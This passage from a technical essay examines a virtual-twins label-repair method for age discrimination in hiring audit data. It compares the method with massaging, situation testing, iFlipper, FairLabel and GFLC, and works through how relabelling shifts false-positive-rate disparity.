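3. Copy the record, change only the age group, and run the copy through the same forest. The copy is the virtual twin.
4. Subtract the prediction for the older version from the prediction for the younger one.

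In an invented example, a 65-year-old woman with a college education applied for an administrative job and got no callback. The forest has only five trees.

| Tree | Prediction as older | Prediction as younger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

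Her estimated τ(x) is 0.07, so being younger would raise her chance of a callback by seven percentage points. In trees 2 and 4, she and her twin reach the same leaf because those trees don't split on age along her path.

This estimate does not mean that age caused her rejection. If the estimate is exactly right, the bounds imply that between 7 and 19 percent of applicants like her would get a callback if younger but not if older. Employers would reject 88 percent of such applicants when older, so among those rejected, the share who would have got a callback if younger is between 0.07/0.88 and 0.19/0.88, or 8 to 22 percent. Even at the upper bound, the employer would probably have rejected her at 30 too. The estimate can still help rank her against other applicants.

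Foster and colleagues then fitted another tree to the estimated effects to describe, using a few features, which patients benefited most. Sariola and colleagues skip this step because they need only the estimates.

### Separate forests and causal forests

Fitting one forest to both groups means that data on younger applicants also inform the predictions for older ones, and vice versa, for instance about how much employers value typing speed. The weakness is that the trees may rarely split on age. They split on the features that most improve their predictions of callbacks, and with a gap of about five points, age may improve them less than other features do. Every tree that doesn't split on age along an applicant's path adds a zero to the average, as trees 2 and 4 did, which shrinks the estimate towards zero.

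This shrinkage probably varies between applicants, because some paths through a tree include a split by age and others don't. The variation matters even to an analyst who uses the estimates only to rank applicants, because it can change their order. Foster and colleagues counter the shrinkage by giving the forest extra features that combine each characteristic with the treatment, so that a single split can separate, for example, younger Spanish speakers from everyone else. Sariola and colleagues describe the simpler version without these features.

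The main alternative is to fit one forest to younger applicants and another to older ones. This keeps age in the model, and each applicant gets a prediction from both forests. However, each forest is trained on fewer applicants, and the two make separate errors. An applicant can appear to have a large effect only because one forest's prediction is too high and the other's is too low. This is a serious risk when the true effects are small.

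Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed, estimate how an effect differs between groups. Their trees split applicants into groups with different callback gaps between younger and older applicants, whereas standard trees split them into groups with different callback rates. In the "honest" version, one half of the data determines the splits and the other half supplies the estimates in each leaf, so chance patterns that influenced the splits do not carry over into the estimates.

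*Estimating Individual Treatment Effect in Observational Data Using Random Forest Methods* (Lu, Sadiq and colleagues, 2017) compared these methods on simulated data with known effects, using 20 features, three outcome models, and samples of 500 and 5,000 people. Virtual twins was more accurate with the extra combined features than without them in every setting, and honest causal forests fell between the two versions. Without those features, virtual twins was among the least accurate methods overall. Separate forests were about as accurate as virtual twins with the extra features. The most accurate method was generally a refinement of separate forests that combined many forests with different settings.

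This is a reason to doubt plain virtual twins, but the ranking may not hold for hiring. In the simulations, the outcome was a continuous number with little noise, and the features influenced who received the treatment. In the age data, the outcome is yes or no and hard to predict, and the researchers randomised the treatment. Because the outcomes are so noisy, the stability of a single forest may matter more than it did in the simulations.

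### Checking the estimates against the experiment

How well a forest predicts callbacks is a poor guide to how well it estimates effects. A program that predicts rejection for everyone in the age data is usually right, yet it implies that age has no effect on anybody. Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, found the same problem in an experiment on ants. They applied one of two kinds of particle to an ant and filmed whether its nestmates groomed it. They then trained 6,480 image models to recognise grooming and used the predictions to estimate the effect of the particles. A model's accuracy at recognising grooming did not reliably indicate how accurately it estimated the effect.

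A randomised experiment allows a better check because the callback gap for a whole group is easy to measure, even though nobody can observe an individual's effect. The average estimate for all applicants in the age data should therefore be close to 4.6 points, and the average for administrative applicants should be close to the gap in administrative jobs.

Estimates can fail this check even when the data come from a perfect experiment. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows this for causal forests, single models, separate models and other common methods. The errors arise partly because a model trained to do well overall may do badly for a particular group, and because the techniques that prevent overfitting can shrink the differences between groups or drop the group variable altogether. The paper provides a statistical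 test for such errors and a correction. The correction removes only part of the measured error, because in a small group much of that error may be noise.

Passing the check would show that the estimates are right on average for the groups tested, but they could still rank applicants incorrectly within a group. That ranking also matters for deciding whose labels to change.

### Forests that have already seen the answer

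A forest can also fail by memorising labels. Each tree is fitted to a random sample containing about 63 percent of the applicants. If the tree keeps splitting until every leaf holds a single applicant, it reproduces the label of everyone in its sample, except applicants with identical features.

A younger applicant who got a callback might have had a true chance of 0.19 of getting one. If the same applicant would have had a chance of 0.12 when older, τ(x) is 0.07. About 63 percent of the trees were trained on this applicant and return the recorded label, 1. If the rest return 0.19 on average, the forest predicts 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.19 = 0.70. If an otherwise identical older applicant always lands in other leaves and gets the correct 0.12, the estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. Most of this estimate comes from the applicant's own callback, and every other younger applicant with a callback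 would have a similar estimate.

The usual solution is out-of-bag prediction, which uses only the trees fitted without an applicant to predict that applicant's outcome. Foster and colleagues use it for the outcome under the person's actual treatment, which corresponds to the age group here. For the twin, they use the whole forest because the altered record was not in the data.

The real applicant's label can still affect the twin's prediction, because the two share every feature except age. If a tree was trained on the applicant and does not split on age along the applicant's path, the twin reaches the same leaf and receives the applicant's label. If this happened in half of the trees trained on the younger applicant above, the twin's prediction would be about 0.40. The real applicant's correct out-of-bag prediction is 0.19, so the estimated effect would be −0.21.

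It is safer to make both predictions with trees fitted without the applicant's data. In one variant, Foster and colleagues divide the data into ten parts and score each part with a forest fitted to the other nine. *When do Words Matter?* (2018) used virtual twins to estimate how replacing a word, such as "shops" with "boutiques", changes readers' perceptions, and it also left the sentence being scored out of the fitting.

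If a forest scores the applicants it was fitted to, its estimates partly reflect the labels they are supposed to correct. Sariola and colleagues avoid this problem in their test data by fitting the forest to the training data and then scoring the test applicants. They also repair the training labels, but their description of that step does not mention out-of-bag predictions, so the training estimates may have this problem.

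The number of trees also affects the precision of the estimates. Sariola and colleagues' random forest classifier has 50 trees and allows leaves with a single applicant. If they used the same settings for virtual twins, nearly every tree would predict either 0 or 1, and the estimates would move in steps of 0.02. For an applicant with predictions of 0.12 and 0.19, the random choice of trees would give the estimated effect a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the effect, if a tree's two predictions were independent. The error would be smaller if trees often gave both versions of the applicant the same prediction. With the 1,000 trees that Foster and colleagues used, the standard error would fall below 0.02.

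### Twins that never occur in the data

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method extrapolates, because it predicts a person's outcome under a treatment they did not receive. In a randomised trial this is usually reasonable, since similar people did receive that treatment. Extrapolation becomes risky when a feature is almost a copy of the treatment.

The feature table in the extended version of Sariola and colleagues' paper includes such a feature, résumé type, with the values young, middle, old, bridging, early bridging and late bridging. The names suggest that most types belong to a single age group, and bridge jobs made sense only for applicants close to retirement. Changing the age of a 65-year-old with a late-bridging résumé to 30 produces a 30-year-old whose résumé shows a move towards retirement. The experiment included no such application, so the overlap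 assumption fails.

The forest still returns a prediction for this twin. Suppose a tree first separates the bridging résumés from the others. Everyone in the bridging branch is older, so the tree cannot split it by age, and the 65-year-old and the twin end up in the same leaf. This tree's estimate of the effect is therefore zero, however strongly employers discriminate. If half the trees do this and the others estimate the effect correctly, the forest's estimate is half the true effect.

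Such errors would affect some applicants more than others. If some older applicants with a young person's work history had the same résumé type as younger applicants, their twins would be realistic and their estimates could be sound. Applicants with bridge histories would have estimates closer to zero. A ranking by estimated effect would then partly reflect how the researchers wrote the résumés.

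The analyst could leave résumé type out, or change it together with age so that the twin has a young person's résumé. Either choice avoids creating impossible applicants, but the estimated effect of age then includes the difference in work history. Whether that is right depends on what "the same applicant at another age" means.

### Whether age can be a treatment

Some scholars doubt that this phrase has a clear meaning. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued, under the slogan "no causation without manipulation," that a cause must be something that could, at least in principle, have been different for the same person. On this view, a drug can be a treatment because a patient might or might not take it, but age, sex and race cannot, because they are attributes of a person.

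Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, raised a deeper objection in 2019 to how the potential outcomes approach handles race. The approach treats race as something an experimenter can change while leaving everything else about a person the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category made up of the meanings and relations that come with it, so no separate "race" remains once everything else is held fixed. On this view, choosing which features should stay the same in a comparison is partly a moral question about what counts as fair treatment, and statistics cannot settle it.

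James Greiner and Donald Rubin replied to the first objection in 2011. They define the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of the characteristic. Researchers can manipulate an employer's perception of an applicant's race, for example by changing the name on a résumé, even though they can't manipulate the race itself. The treatment then occurs when the employer first perceives the characteristic, so everything that happened earlier, such as the applicant's schooling, can be held constant.

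The reply fits audit studies well. The applicants in the age experiment are fictional, and employers infer their ages from information on a page. The researchers could assign that information at random, and its effect on employers is the kind of discrimination they set out to measure. The reply fits less well when analysts apply virtual twins to records of real people. *Use of machine learning to examine disparities* did so for patients in treatment for substance use disorders, with an immutable characteristic as the treatment variable. Nobody assigned that characteristic at random, so the estimated effect may also include unmeasured differences between the groups.

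Greiner and Rubin do not fully answer Kohler-Hausmann, because someone still has to decide what else changes when the perceived age changes. Neumark and colleagues faced this choice when they wrote the résumés for their study. The large callback gap for janitors mostly disappeared when the older men's résumés listed a full work history, because experience then increased with age instead of staying fixed. An analyst who creates virtual twins makes the same choice by deciding which features to copy.

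## How the estimates are used to change labels

Once every applicant has an estimated effect of age, Sariola and colleagues use a short procedure (Algorithm 1) to change the labels. It uses the callback rates to determine how many labels to change and the estimates to determine whose.

### Algorithm 1 line by line

Without its comment lines, the algorithm has five steps. The hat on τ̂ marks an estimate.

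1. Fit a random forest to the training data.
2. Use the forest to compute τ̂, by virtual twins, for each applicant in the test data.
3. Compare the callback rates of the two age groups. While they differ, carry out steps 4 and 5 and compare again.
4. Among younger applicants with label 1, find the one with the largest τ̂ and change the label to 0.
5. Among older applicants with label 0, find the one with the smallest τ̂ and change the label to 1.

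The word "smallest" in step 5 is as printed, although it conflicts with the purpose that the paper gives for the step.

A changed label no longer meets the condition in its step, so the next round moves on to the next applicant. The loop never refits the forest or updates the estimates. It is therefore equivalent to sorting the list of younger applicants with callbacks and the list of older applicants without callbacks once each, then changing the same number of labels from the top of each list.

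The printed steps cover only the test data, but the researchers also apply the procedure separately to the training data. They use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and does five runs, each using a different part as the test data and the other four as the training data. Each applicant is therefore in the test data once and in the training data four times, and the same callback may be reversed in one run and left unchanged in another.

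### Why about 408 pairs of labels change

An analyst can calculate the number of rounds from the published counts of 2,505 callbacks to 13,401 younger applicants and 3,587 callbacks to 25,532 older ones. After *k* rounds, the two rates are

(2,505 − k) / 13,401 and (3,587 + k) / 25,532

The two groups' callback rates are equal when *k*, the number of rounds, is 408.09. After 408 rounds, 2,097 younger and 3,995 older applicants have a callback, or 15.6 percent of each group. Reaching this point means changing 816 labels, or 2.1 percent of the data. It reverses 16 percent of the callbacks to younger applicants but only 1.9 percent of the rejections of older ones.

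Because *k* is not a whole number, the rates in the full data never become exactly equal. A program that followed step 3 literally would pass 408 swaps and continue until no younger applicant had a callback left. A working version has to stop when the gap is smallest or when it first changes sign. In a typical cross-validation run, this version would make about 326 swaps in the training data and 82 in the test data.

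Each round removes one callback and adds one, so the total stays at 6,092. This suits an employer with a fixed number of interview slots, and the researchers likewise let every classifier call back 16 percent of applicants. An analyst could instead change the total, either by taking employers' treatment of younger applicants as the standard and raising the older group's rate to match, or by taking their treatment of older applicants as the standard and lowering the younger group's rate.

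| Standard | Callbacks removed from younger applicants | Callbacks added for older applicants | Labels changed | Callback rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same total number of callbacks | 408 | 408 | 816 | 15.6% |
| Treatment of younger applicants | 0 | 1,186 | 1,186 | 18.7% |
| Treatment of older applicants | 622 | 0 | 622 | 14.0% |

The data do not show which of the three standards is right. If employers have a fixed number of interviews, an older applicant's lost callback goes to somebody else, but that person may well be a real applicant who is not in the data. The fictitious applicants could then have received more callbacks in total without discrimination. If employers call back everyone who seems good enough, the second row is the natural standard, because discrimination then takes callbacks from older applicants without giving any to younger ones.

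The choice of standard also affects the two questions Sariola and colleagues use to motivate the repair. They ask whether a younger applicant who got a callback would still have got it if older, and whether a rejected older applicant would have got one if younger. Each question judges applicants in one group by how the other group is treated. Changing labels to match the correct answers to both questions would remove at least 622 callbacks from younger applicants and add at least 1,186 for older ones. At these minimums, the younger group's callback rate would fall to 14.0 percent and the older group's would rise to 18.7 percent, which is the original gap in reverse.

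The equal-rates rule prevents this by stopping at 66 percent of the minimum for younger applicants and 34 percent of the minimum for older ones. So even with perfect estimates, many decisions that depended on age would keep their recorded labels.

### The largest or the smallest effect

τ̂ estimates how much being younger would raise an applicant's chance of a callback, so the older applicants whom age harmed most should have the largest values. But the algorithm as printed selects the applicants with the smallest values. Three invented older applicants, all rejected, illustrate the difference.

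| Applicant | Predicted chance if older | Predicted chance if younger | τ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| G | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

By the reasoning in the text, F should be the first to receive a callback, but under the printed rule H is first. H's chances would have been worse at a younger age, so age is an unlikely reason for H's rejection. An estimate can be strongly negative only if the prediction for the older version of the applicant is high, so the printed rule would tend to promote older applicants who already had good chances at their real age.

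Both rules result in 408 swaps and equal callback rates, so readers cannot tell from the final rates which rule the researchers used. But the 408 older applicants with the largest estimates are entirely different people from the 408 with the smallest. The choice of rule can also affect FPRD, because a classifier is more likely to call back applicants like H than applicants like F.

The same wording appears in the July 2025 version and the 2026 conference version. The program may use a different sign convention from the paper's formula, which subtracts the older prediction from the younger one for everybody. If the program instead subtracts the twin's prediction from the prediction at the applicant's real age, F's value becomes 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20, and selecting the smallest value correctly picks F. Younger applicants' values stay the same, so step 4 would also be correct. Alternatively, the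 printed line may contain a slip that is not in the program. The researchers' public code should settle the matter, which the two published versions leave unresolved. Only the rule in the text, which takes the largest effects first in both groups, makes sense as label repair.

### What a ranking by effect gets wrong

Even that rule has a weakness, because it concentrates the changes where the effects are largest. Suppose there are two kinds of applicant, each with 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and the forest estimates every effect exactly. Being younger raises the chance of a callback by ten percentage points for the first kind and by four for the second. Equalizing the overall callback rates takes 70 swaps.

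| Callbacks per 1,000 | First kind, younger | First kind, older | Second kind, younger | Second kind, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 250 | 150 | 200 | 160 |
| All swaps where the effect is largest | 180 | 220 | 200 | 160 |
| Swaps in proportion to the gap | 200 | 200 | 180 | 180 |

All 70 swaps go to the first kind, where older applicants now have a four-point advantage. The second kind still has its original four-point gap. The overall rates are equal only because the two gaps cancel out. Fifty swaps among the first kind and 20 among the second would have removed both gaps. Real estimates take more distinct values, so the swaps would be more spread out, but the rule would still overcorrect at the top of the list and leave the rest unchanged.

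A large estimated effect also doesn't make it likely that age decided a particular applicant's outcome. If age decided only as many outcomes as the callback rates require, 408 people chosen at random from each list would include only about 101 younger and 22 older applicants whose outcome depended on age.

A good ranking should find more. But even if being younger would raise a rejected older applicant's chance of a callback from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase more than four times the average effect, the probability that age decided the rejection is at most 33 percent. The repaired labels can give the groups plausible callback rates without reliably identifying who suffered discrimination. Sariola and colleagues warn that the method may introduce new biases, depending on whose labels it changes.

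### Massaging

Swapping labels between groups until their rates match is an older idea. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call it "massaging". They calculate the number of swaps directly:

M = difference in positive rates × (size of group 1 × size of group 2) / total size

For the age data, the formula gives 408.09, as does Algorithm 1. Kamiran and Calders round up, so they would make 409 swaps and leave older applicants with a tiny advantage. They also prove that no other method can equalise the rates with fewer changes if the total number of positive labels must stay the same.

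The methods differ in whose labels they change. Massaging trains a model to predict the recorded label and ranks everyone by the predicted probability of a positive one. It then promotes the highest-ranked rejected members of the disadvantaged group and demotes the lowest-ranked accepted members of the favoured group. In Kamiran and Calders's example, employers accepted four of five men and two of five women, so one swap makes it three of five for each. The rejected woman with the highest predicted probability, 40 percent, gets a positive label, and the accepted man with the lowest, 69 percent, gets a negative one.

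Massaging changes the labels of the cases closest to the border between acceptance and rejection, which should do the least damage to accuracy. It can select very different younger applicants from Algorithm 1. Suppose two younger applicants both have callbacks. The first has a predicted callback chance of 0.35 if younger and 0.15 if older, and the second has chances of 0.08 and 0.07. Algorithm 1 removes the first applicant's callback, because age helped that applicant more. Massaging removes the second applicant's callback, because that applicant looks weaker, even though age hardly mattered.

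Kamiran and Calders change only the training labels and test on the recorded ones. They argue that guessing which labels are wrong would bias the evaluation towards methods that rely on the same guess. Sariola and colleagues repair both the training and test labels. This avoids rewarding a classifier for copying discrimination, but a classifier trained on repaired labels may do well partly because the same method produced the test labels.

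### Situation testing and matched pairs

Situation testing originally meant an in-person audit with matched people. In *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) imitate this with existing records. For each person, they find the most similar people in the protected group and the most similar people outside it, and compare how decision-makers treated the two sets. If the difference is significant, they mark the person as discriminated against and change the decision before training a classifier.

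The difference between the two sets is also an estimate of τ(x), made using neighbours instead of the forest. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang, Wu and Wu made this connection explicit by treating the search for comparable people as a causal inference problem. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri later applied the approach to classifiers' decisions, asking what a model would have decided if the person had belonged to another group.

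Situation testing has no quota and changes every label that the test flags as discriminatory, so the final rates need not be equal. This is an advantage in ordinary records, where nobody knows what the rates should be, but it requires accurate estimates for individuals. In the age data, comparing 50 younger neighbours with 50 older ones would give a standard error of about seven percentage points, while the average effect is under five, so most of the largest differences would be due to chance.

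Verma, Ernst and Just proposed in 2021 to remove suspect cases instead of changing their labels. According to Sariola and colleagues, the method finds matched pairs with different labels and assumes that discrimination affected the member about whom the classifier is less confident. Removing a case avoids having to decide what its correct label would have been. But low confidence is weak evidence of discrimination, since a classifier may be unsure about someone simply because the features predict little, as is usual with callbacks.

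### Fewest changes for similar people

*iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2023) is based on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. It links every pair of similar people and counts a violation when their labels differ. It then searches for the fewest label changes that bring the violations, weighted by similarity, below a chosen limit. No fast exact method is known, so it solves an easier approximate version of the problem and rounds the result.

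A method that changes one label at a time can get stuck. If four people form a chain of similar pairs with the labels 1, 1, 0 and 0, the only violation is between the middle two. Changing either of their labels moves the violation along the chain, so removing it requires two changes at once. On census data that started with about 66,000 units of weighted violation, a one-at-a-time method could not get below about 4,600, while iFlipper met limits as low as 100.

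The measure of similarity leaves out sensitive attributes such as sex. A younger applicant with a callback and an older one without can count as a violation if their résumés match, but so can two younger applicants whose employers made different choices, and iFlipper therefore doesn't separate discrimination from ordinary disagreement. In the age data, about 84 percent of the labels are rejections, so making the labels of similar applicants agree with the fewest changes would usually mean taking callbacks away, from older as well as younger applicants. Zhang, Tae and colleagues note that in the extreme case, a data set in which everyone is rejected has no violations, but the model trained on it is useless.

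### FairLabel

*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) trains a model only on the favoured group, so that it learns how decision-makers treated that group, and then applies it to the disadvantaged group. Labels in the disadvantaged group are changed from 0 to 1 where the model predicts 1. An optional second stage trains a model on the disadvantaged group and changes labels in the favoured group from 1 to 0 where that model predicts 0. The analyst can adjust the cut-off for changing a label until the groups' positive rates are nearly equal.

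In the terms of the age experiment, the first stage estimates a rejected older applicant's chance of a callback if younger, p₁(x), but does not subtract the chance if older, p₀(x). Whether subtracting improves the ranking depends on how an applicant's two potential outcomes are related, which no experiment of this kind can show:

- If the two outcomes are independent among people with the same features, the probability that a rejected older applicant would have got a callback if younger is exactly p₁(x), and FairLabel's ranking is the right one.
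- If being younger never costs anyone a callback, the probability is (p₁(x) − p₀(x)) / (1 − p₀(x)), which is close to the effect itself when callbacks are rare.

The second case seems more realistic in hiring, because an employer who rejects a résumé for reasons unrelated to age would probably reject it whatever the applicant's age.

Sengamedu and Pham tested FairLabel on artificial data for which they knew the correct labels. They used three methods to generate sets of 100,000 cases with ten features each, and assigned group membership at random. After adding noise unrelated to group membership, they injected bias by changing labels in one direction for members of one group, at a rate of 0.2 in the main results. They compared FairLabel with a baseline that trains one model on both groups and changes the disadvantaged group's negative labels to positive wherever the model predicts a positive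 label.

| | FairLabel | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flip rate | 86.7% | 71.9% |
| "Missed flip rate" | 20.0% | 11.5% |

The first row is the share of injected errors that the method corrected. The second row, which the paper defines loosely, seems to measure wrong changes, since Sengamedu and Pham say that FairLabel "incorrectly flips labels at a slightly higher rate". It cannot be the share of injected errors left in place, because that would be 13.3 percent for FairLabel. If it is the share of correct negative labels that the method changes, FairLabel introduces a considerable number of errors. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, half of whom merit a positive label, the injected bias would make about ten labels wrong. FairLabel would correct about nine of them and introduce about ten new errors.

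The test is also much easier than hiring. In the linear version, the features fully determine the label before the researchers add noise, so a model can learn the rule almost perfectly. In the age data, few applicants of any age have a predicted chance above one half. With an ordinary cut-off, FairLabel would change hardly any older applicants' labels. With a lower one, its changes would depend on small differences between uncertain predictions.

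Three standard data sets had no correct labels for comparison, so Sengamedu and Pham divided the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions by the favoured group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Training on the changed labels raised the ratio from 0.31 to 0.67 for census incomes, from 0.90 to 1.03 for German credit risks, and from 0.62 to 1.16 for criminal reoffending. In the last two cases, the disadvantaged group ended up with the higher rate.

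### Graph-based label correction

Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, combine several of these ideas in one score for each person:

score = 0.2 × classifier's uncertainty + 0.6 × disagreement with neighbours + 0.2 × gain in parity

The second term compares a person's label with those of the ten most similar people, giving closer neighbours more weight. Sulaiman and Roy first use Ricci curvature, a geometric measure, to adjust the strength of the links between neighbours. The third term is how much changing that person's label alone would improve the ratio between the groups' positive rates. The method changes the labels of the highest-scoring people first.

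GFLC again calculates the number of changes from the groups' positive rates, but it moves each group only to within 5 percent of the overall rate. In the age data, this would remove 304 callbacks from younger applicants and add 209 for older ones, leaving rates of 16.4 and 14.9 percent respectively. This would take 513 changes instead of 816, and the total number of callbacks would fall by 95.

Sulaiman and Roy tested the method on a data set of one million bank account applications, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. They shuffled the applicants' ages to break any link between age and fraud, then changed 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels of applicants aged 50 or over. After correcting the labels with GFLC or an earlier method, Fair-OBNC, they trained a classifier and tested it on clean labels.

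| AUC on clean labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFLC | 0.874 | 0.843 | 0.799 |
| Fair-OBNC | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.752 |

The comparison somewhat favors GFLC, because its figures come from one chosen configuration, while Fair-OBNC's are averages over 50 random configurations. The shuffling also made equal rates the correct target, much as random assignment does in an audit study. The injected errors were easy to notice at the group level, because with 5 percent of labels wrong, the recorded fraud rate among older applicants would rise from about 1 percent to about 6 percent.

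### What treatment effects add

Massaging ranks people by their predicted outcome in their actual group, and FairLabel by their predicted outcome in the other group. Algorithm 1 uses the difference between the two predictions, so it comes closer to measuring whether group membership affected the outcome. Situation testing makes the same kind of comparison using similar people from each group, so estimating treatment effects is closer to earlier methods than the terminology suggests.

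The audit study is the larger improvement. Massaging imposes equal rates on any data set, even if one group is better qualified. Sariola (2025) reports in *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, a summary of doctoral research, that popular methods for equalising outcomes began to create discrimination when the researchers made one group of applicants truly more qualified. Randomly assigning résumés justifies equal rates in a way that ordinary records cannot, apart from the doubts about unobserved variation and work histories. But it justifies only the number of label changes, so it would equally support 408 swaps by massaging.

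All these methods also learn from the recorded labels they are meant to correct, and none of them can use information the résumé leaves out, such as the employer's attitude to age. Whether choosing labels by treatment effect works better than the alternatives therefore has to be tested. Sariola and colleagues compare their repair only with unchanged data and EBR training, and they call for a larger comparison with other methods. Massaging and swapping 408 randomly chosen pairs would be especially useful additions, because either would produce the same callback rates as Algorithm 1 and differ only in whose labels change.

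## What repaired test labels show about a classifier

Repairing only the test labels doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so any change in its FPRD must come from the labels. Sariola and colleagues use this to check whether EBR training removes age discrimination from a classifier or only appears to. Their published figures change sign when the test labels change, but the change is larger than the repair should be able to produce.

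### Two classifiers and four combinations of data

Sariola and colleagues train a random forest with 50 trees and a neural network with three layers of 128, 64 and 32 units to predict callbacks. They chose ordinary models because they wanted to study the effects of the data. In each of the five cross-validation runs, they count the top 16 percent of scores as predicted callbacks, and they average each result over the five runs.

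The experiment covers four combinations of training and test data.

| Training data | Test labels |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Recorded |
| EBR (some rejected older applicants deleted) | Recorded |
| EBR | Repaired |
| Repaired | Repaired |

The second and third combinations differ only in the test labels, so comparing them shows the effect of changing those labels. The experiment doesn't include a combination of unchanged training data and repaired test labels, so its results cannot be used to measure how much EBR training helps on repaired labels.

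Neither classifier predicts callbacks well. With unchanged data, the forest has an AUC of 0.576 and the network about 0.59. Their accuracies are 77.6 and 78.3 percent, below the 84 percent from rejecting everyone. A classifier this close to chance predicts callbacks for nearly as large a share of the negatives as of all applicants, so its overall false positive rate should be about 0.15.

### The change of sign

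With unchanged training data and recorded test labels, the forest has an FPRD of 0.038, meaning that it predicts callbacks for rejected younger applicants more often than for rejected older ones. After EBR training, the FPRD is −0.031, which suggests that the training slightly overcorrected in favor of older applicants. On repaired test labels, however, the EBR-trained forest has an FPRD of 0.042, which suggests that older applicants are still at a disadvantage.

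Sariola and colleagues prefer the second conclusion. EBR training equalises the callback rates but leaves the wrong labels in place, so in their view the classifier still learns to favour underqualified younger applicants. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* similarly warns that an intervention that closes the gap measured on corrupted labels could widen the true one. That study could check its results against clean labels, but the age data have only repaired ones.

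The FPRD of 0.042 also doesn't show that EBR training failed. It is close to the 0.038 for the forest trained on unchanged data, but the two figures were calculated with different test labels. If repairing the test labels also raised the FPRD of the forest trained on unchanged data, EBR training may have removed much of the disparity.

For the network, FPRD after EBR training is 0.095 on repaired labels. This is the "absolute ~10% disparity" in Sariola and colleagues' abstract, a difference of 9.5 percentage points between two false positive rates for the worse of the two classifiers. They suggest that models with more degrees of freedom may be more susceptible to label bias. Two models are too few to establish this, and a forest whose trees can grow until each leaf holds one applicant is also very flexible. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), however, found in *Quantifying and mitigating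 the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* that models with very many parameters were less sensitive than smaller ones to random errors in training labels.

### Doubling the callback gap

Sariola and colleagues repeat the experiment on data with a larger gap in callback rates between age groups. They randomly delete older applicants who received a callback until the gap is ten percentage points, about twice the original. By the published counts, they remove about 1,500 of the 3,587 older applicants with callbacks. EBR training then requires deleting about 12,900 of the 21,945 rejected older applicants across the whole data set, instead of about 6,300.

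| Forest after EBR training | FPRD, recorded test labels | FPRD, repaired test labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | −0.031 | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Doubled gap | −0.038 | 0.133 | 0.171 |

The difference more than doubles. Sariola and colleagues conclude that label bias can do more damage where there is more discrimination.

But deleting these applicants doesn't add any wrong labels to the data. Everyone deleted was an older applicant with a callback, so the rejected older applicants and the younger applicants with callbacks are the same people as before. An employer who discriminated more would have rejected some of the qualified older applicants, leaving them in the data with the wrong label, but here they are missing. The repair still changes about 860 pairs of labels instead of 408, because the gap is wider. The larger difference in FPRD may therefore only reflect the larger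 number of changes.

A better simulation would keep all the applicants and change about 1,370 older applicants' callbacks to rejections. This would also produce a ten-point gap, and the researchers would know which labels were wrong.

### How far relabelling can move FPRD

If the classifier's decisions stay fixed, the number of swaps limits how far FPRD can move. Fogliato and colleagues derive this kind of limit for a group with hidden positives. The group's true false positive rate is lowest if the classifier gave every hidden positive a callback, and highest if it gave callbacks to none of them. They consider both extremes unlikely in practice, but the recorded data alone are usually not enough to rule them out.

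Algorithm 1 changes labels in both groups, so the calculation needs a term for each. Let *k* be the number of swaps. For each group, let *N* be the number of recorded negatives (10,896 for younger applicants and 21,945 for older ones), *f* the false positive rate on the recorded labels, and *s* the share of relabelled applicants to whom the classifier gives a callback. The subscripts y and o stand for younger and older.

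Among younger applicants, *k* positives become negatives. The number of negatives rises to N_y + k, and the number of false positives rises by s_y × k. Among older applicants, *k* negatives become positives, so both numbers fall. Subtracting the old rates from the new ones gives

change in FPRD = [k / (N_y + k)] × (s_y − f_y) + [k / (N_o − k)] × (s_o − f_o)

The formula reproduces the result of the earlier example, which has 100 negatives and 20 changed labels in each group. The younger group contributes (20/120) × (0.75 − 0.30) = 0.075, and the older group contributes (20/80) × (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.1375. Together they raise FPRD by 0.2125, from 0.10 to 0.3125.

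For the age data, with 408 swaps, the formula becomes

change in FPRD = 0.0361 × (s_y − f_y) + 0.0189 × (s_o − f_o)

A swap changes the younger group's rate nearly twice as much because the group has about half as many negatives. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept a model fixed and flipped up to 30 percent of the test labels at random. On every task, calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest.

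The change in FPRD is largest if the classifier called back every relabelled applicant and almost no other negatives. Both shares are then 1 and both false positive rates are close to 0, so the limit is 0.0361 + 0.0189 = 0.055. This limit is too high, because a classifier that has little skill and calls back 16 percent of applicants must have many false positives. If its overall false positive rate is 0.15 and its FPRD is −0.031, the group rates are about 0.129 and 0.160, and the limit falls to 0.047.

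Using these rates, the next table shows how the result depends on whose labels change.

| Relabelled applicants to whom the classifier gives a callback | Change in FPRD | New FPRD |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.008 | −0.039 |
| As many as in a random choice of 408 pairs | about +0.002 | −0.029 |
| Half | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| All | +0.047 | +0.016 |
| Published result | +0.073 | +0.042 |

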